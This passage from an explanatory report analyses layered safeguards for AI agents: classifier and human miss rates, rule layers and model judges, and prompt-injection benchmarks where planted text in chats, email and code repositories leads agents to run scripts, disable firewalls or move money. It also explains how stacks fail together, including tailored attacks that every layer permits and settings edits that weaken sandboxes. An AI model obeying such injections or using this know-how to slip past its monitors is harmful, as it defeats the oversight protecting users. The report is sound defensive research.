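Both miss rates must also be measured on the same attacks. Alotaibi and Ahmed tested safeguards on two older open models against jailbreaks, in which a user tries to make a model break its own rules. A filter for improbable text blocked every prompt that ended in a precomputed attack string, but none of 100 fluently worded prompts. A guard model missed 4% of the fluent prompts. Multiplying the filter's 0% miss rate on attack strings by the guard's 4% on fluent prompts gives a combined miss rate of 0%, but the pair would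 still miss 4% of the fluent prompts because the filter blocks none of them.

Accurate miss rates for each layer may still not show how well the layers work together, because one layer can change what the next one receives. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates based on measuring each layer separately were too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to tell. They predicted that the full stack would refuse 60% of harmless requests, but it refused 83%.

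### What the tester study's counts imply

In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, people and the auto mode classifier judged the same dangerous commands, so their miss rates can be compared directly. The published counts are enough to fill in this table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

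Of the 1,053 commands, the classifier missed 116 and people missed 910. If the two failed independently, about 100 commands would have got past both (116 × 910 ÷ 1,053), but 110 did. People refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5.2% (6) of the 116 it missed.

The correlation is only about 0.09, but with miss rates this far apart, it could not exceed 0.14 even if people had caught none of the classifier's misses. A shortfall this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred if every command were a separate case. Anthropic doesn't say how many different commands it used, and if a few of them appeared many times, the evidence is weaker.

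The simplest explanation for the overlap is that some dangerous commands look more harmless than others to any reviewer, whether a person or a classifier. Fatigue probably doesn't explain it, because fatigue doesn't affect the classifier.

People added little protection mainly because they missed 86% of the dangerous commands, not because their misses overlapped with the classifier's. The classifier alone missed 11.0% of the commands. Adding the human testers reduced this to 10.4%, and it would have fallen only to 9.5% if their misses had been independent of the classifier's.

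One study isn't enough to establish how this pair would work in practice. In auto mode, nobody normally reviews the commands that the classifier allows, so the 110 joint misses come from a combination that the product doesn't use. People who knew that a classifier had already approved a command might also be less careful than these testers.

### Rules and judges

A person and a classifier both judge whether an action seems harmful, so some overlap in their failures is unsurprising. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether the failures of layers that work in different ways overlap less. The test used 1,119 labelled agent actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. One layer was a set of 174 rules that match patterns in an action's text, and four language models acted as judges.

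| Pair | Individual miss rates | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and a model judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 of 560) |
| Two model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 of 560) |

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by the logarithm of the layers' typical miss rate. For the two judges in the table, this gives ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3 layers. Across all pairs, two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 independent layers, and the rules plus one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. Choosing judges from different companies made no clear difference.

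These results give limited support for combining different mechanisms. Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges but could not establish that they were independent. The actions came from fixed sets, and an attacker who knows the rules could write an action that matches none of them. Even a layer that fails independently can fail too often to be useful, and the rules missed 52.9% of harmful actions in a set about cloud services and similar infrastructure, which they weren't written for.

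Improving one layer may also leave the whole stack no safer. When Yang added rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth, but a stack that already had three judges caught nothing new, because the judges were already blocking everything the extra rules caught.

Some layers pass difficult cases to a person, so their miss rate depends partly on that person's decisions. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 harmful actions to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if these count as caught and 9.8% if they don't. If the reviewers approved actions as readily as Anthropic's testers did, the miss rate would be about 8.7%.

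### Two layers on a live agent

Most of these studies judge actions without running them. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, May 2026) tested a two-layer defence on OpenClaw, an agent with access to a shell, the web and messaging services. The agent ran on a real virtual machine with test accounts for email and chat, and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a small balance. The benchmark's 169 attacks arrive through three group chats, email, a local file, public code repositories and an online tutorial. The attackers' aims include running an untrusted script, disabling the firewall and transferring money.

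Zhao and colleagues tested an added defence with a pattern matcher, which scans text for six kinds of suspicious content before the model reads it, and a policy gate, which allows each tool call, blocks it or sends it to a person. Without this defence, attack success ranged from 10.7% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 29.6% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. They tested the defence with only one model, GPT-5.3-Codex, and attack success fell from 27.2% to 0%.

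During 123 harmless tasks, the gate sent 8 of 899 tool calls to a person and blocked one, so it interrupted at most nine tasks. The figures don't show whether the agent finished those tasks, and the paper doesn't report what share of tasks the agent completed with or without the defence.

The zero may not hold for other attacks. Seven of the gate's rules covered resources that appear in the benchmark, such as the wallet and the firewall, and Zhao and colleagues say they tailored the defence to these attacks. They also count an attack as intercepted if the gate sends it to a person for review, but they don't report how many were sent. An inattentive reviewer could let some of those through.

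The test also doesn't show how much each layer contributed, because Zhao and colleagues didn't test them separately. The gate uses the pattern matcher's findings as one of its inputs, so when the matcher misses an attack, the gate also has less evidence to act on. The gate, rather than the matcher, probably stopped the four repository attacks, all of which succeeded without the defence. Those attacks hid harmful code in a package, where the matcher had no planted instructions to recognise.

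### Removing layers one by one

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested two filters separately and together on AgentDojo. One removes unnecessary private data from the agent's tool calls, and the other removes suspicious instructions from tool results.

| Filters | Attack success | Tasks completed without attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.7% | 83.0% |
| Tool calls only | 18.2% | 70.0% |
| Tool results only | 0% | 74.1% |
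| Both | 0% | 58.4% |

Adding the tool-call filter to the result filter made the agent less useful and did not measurably improve security. However, the result filter had already stopped every attack, so the test could not show what the tool-call filter would do if the result filter failed. *MutMem* (2026), which studies text planted in an agent's long-term memory, reports the same problem. One layer kept all the planted text out of the agent's selected memories, so a later layer had nothing to withhold and its value remained unknown.

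In *DefenseComposer*, a much larger comparison, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 65 combinations drawn from 13 defences against an undefended baseline agent. These included five stacks of four defences and every smaller combination within each stack. The researchers then designed attacks against three of the four-defence stacks.

| Defences | Harmless tasks completed | Success of standard attacks | Success of tailored attacks |
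|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 14–44% |
| Delimiters and a limit on available tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 8% |
| A check on tool calls and a filter for results | 50.0% | 0.0% | 11% |
| Text marking, two result filters and a check on tool calls | 5.0% | 0.0% | 8% |

The four-defence stack stopped every standard attack but also kept the agent from doing almost anything. It did no better against tailored attacks than the pair of defences that preserved most of the agent's usefulness. Each stack faced its own set of tailored attacks, so the small differences in the last column mean little.

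Chen and colleagues attributed 30 of the four-defence stack's 38 failures on harmless tasks to interactions between defences. In one combination, a defence added marker text to a file's identifier, so the agent asked for a file that didn't exist. In another test, a marker made the title "Help me" long enough to trigger a filter, which deleted the first word as a suspected instruction. Fixing one such conflict raised the stack's task completion from 5% to 35%, and still none of the standard attacks succeeded.

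Most of the 13 defences in the study rewrite or filter text that the agent and the other defences also read, so they can easily interfere with one another. None of them is a sandbox. A sandbox doesn't change that text, and the study gives no reason to expect that adding one would cause the same conflicts.

"Removing a layer" can mean different things. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş (2026), in *Deletion Is Not Substitution*, studied their own gateway for tool calls, in which a classifier judges only the cases that earlier stages leave uncertain. Switching the classifier off changed between 12 and 674 of 25,000 decisions, depending on how the gateway then handled those cases. Leaving it running but holding its output constant showed that its output could change at most 152 decisions. Removing approval from Claude Code is ambiguous in the same way, because the mode that bypasses approval prompts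 can also loosen the sandbox.

### Common causes of failure

The hardest attacks for layered defences to stop are those that every layer misses for the same reason. In Anthropic's phishing exercise, the user entered the harmful instructions, so neither the model nor a classifier had anything unusual to detect.

*Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) found a similar problem with attacks that tamper with the user's own task instead of adding a new one. It tested Progent and DRIFT, which checks calls against a plan and strips suspected injections from tool results. Progent's list of permitted tools, DRIFT's plan check and DRIFT's judge of whether a call fits the task blocked none of the attacked calls. Only checks on the values inside the calls blocked any, probably because a tampered task still uses the expected tools. Combining different checks doesn't help if they all examine the part of the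 action that the attacker left unchanged.

A mistake about who the user is can also defeat several layers. In LivePI, every group-chat attack succeeded against all five models. OpenClaw assigned the same role to messages from strangers in the group as to messages from the agent's owner, so changing the model didn't help. The same error would mislead a classifier that relies on the user's messages to decide what is authorised.

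Settings files are another shared weakness. Claude Code's settings help determine whether the sandbox runs, which servers it permits, which commands need approval and which hooks run automatically. Anyone who can edit them could weaken several layers at once. Miss rates measured with the correct settings don't include this risk. Christodorescu and colleagues class an attack on Amp, another coding agent, as a failure of tamper resistance, meaning that an attacker could influence something the system's security depended on.

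Layers may also share code that their developers wrote themselves. Anthropic concluded from its own products that the weakest layer is the one you built yourself. The hypervisors and gVisor it used had withstood years of attention from capable attackers, but its custom proxy had not, and it failed. In Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic's proxies enforce file and network policy and can also inspect tool results before the model reads them. This is convenient, but one fault in a proxy could affect several of those protections.

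An attacker who knows the whole stack can search for an action that every layer permits. Chen and colleagues automated this search, allowing up to five attempts per task. They found at least one successful attack on each of the three stacks, including those that had stopped every standard attack. Many of these attacks resembled ordinary data, such as changed billing details or updated contact links. If layers fail almost independently on a fixed set of attacks, that is therefore only weak evidence that they will do so against an attacker who can choose the cases they all miss.

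### How layers change one another

Adding a layer can change how well the existing ones work. Claude Code's sandbox, for example, cut permission prompts by 84%, and Cowork's virtual machine hid the agent's code from security software.

People also adjust their behaviour. Anthropic says that a tight boundary allows looser oversight, and it supplies a container configuration that lets Claude Code run without approval for each action. In its usage data, experienced users approve actions automatically about twice as often as new users but also interrupt the agent more often, so they seem to replace one kind of supervision with another. Garner Health made auto mode the default for all 550 employees and no longer depends on hand-written lists of permitted commands. This may be an improvement, since many such lists allow almost anything, but it also replaces a deterministic control with a probabilistic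 one.

Relaxing one layer because of another can be reasonable. Suppose a sandbox stops 90% of attacks and a careful person refuses half of the rest, so that 5% succeed. If confidence in the sandbox makes the person refuse only 14%, the success rate rises to 8.6%, which is still much better than the 50% that would get past the careful person alone. But if the sandbox is missing and nobody knows, the relaxed person is the only protection, and 86% of attacks succeed. A silent fallback, like the one in CrewAI's code tool, can therefore weaken both layers.

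### Complexity and false confidence

Critics of layered defence can cite these interactions as a reason to use fewer layers. Each added layer needs maintenance, may break something else, and can make people feel safer than they are.

Some layers are also less active than their developers believe. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş discovered that their gateway's classifier had been running with a setting meant for a different family of models, which distorted its input. Correcting the error hardly changed the gateway's accuracy, because the rest of the system usually determined the outcome regardless of the classifier's answer. Neither problem was visible in the overall accuracy figure. *The Price of Safety* (2026) combined four defences for an agent's memory. One defence blocked another's access to the stored data, so the second failed on every question. The researchers noticed because the program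 crashed, but warn that a silent failure could have looked like a valid result.

Added defences can help the attacker. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences made agents more susceptible to indirect injection, apparently by distracting them. Paraphrasing also made two models more susceptible in the INFUSE tests.

This is a good argument against adding another text filter or model judge without testing the result. It is a much weaker argument against adding a sandbox, which can work even if the model is confused. A file rule that blocks the agent's access to credentials may add more protection than a second judge from another company, even if the judge scores better when tested alone.

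Developers can check for false confidence by making each layer fail on purpose. For instance, they can fix a classifier's answer at "allow" or stop the sandbox from starting, then see whether the other layers hold and whether anyone receives a warning. Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş propose running the fixed-answer test automatically whenever the software changes, so developers notice if a layer's decisions stop reaching the output. Developers also need to test the layers together, using attacks designed for the whole stack and counting the ordinary tasks the agent still completes.
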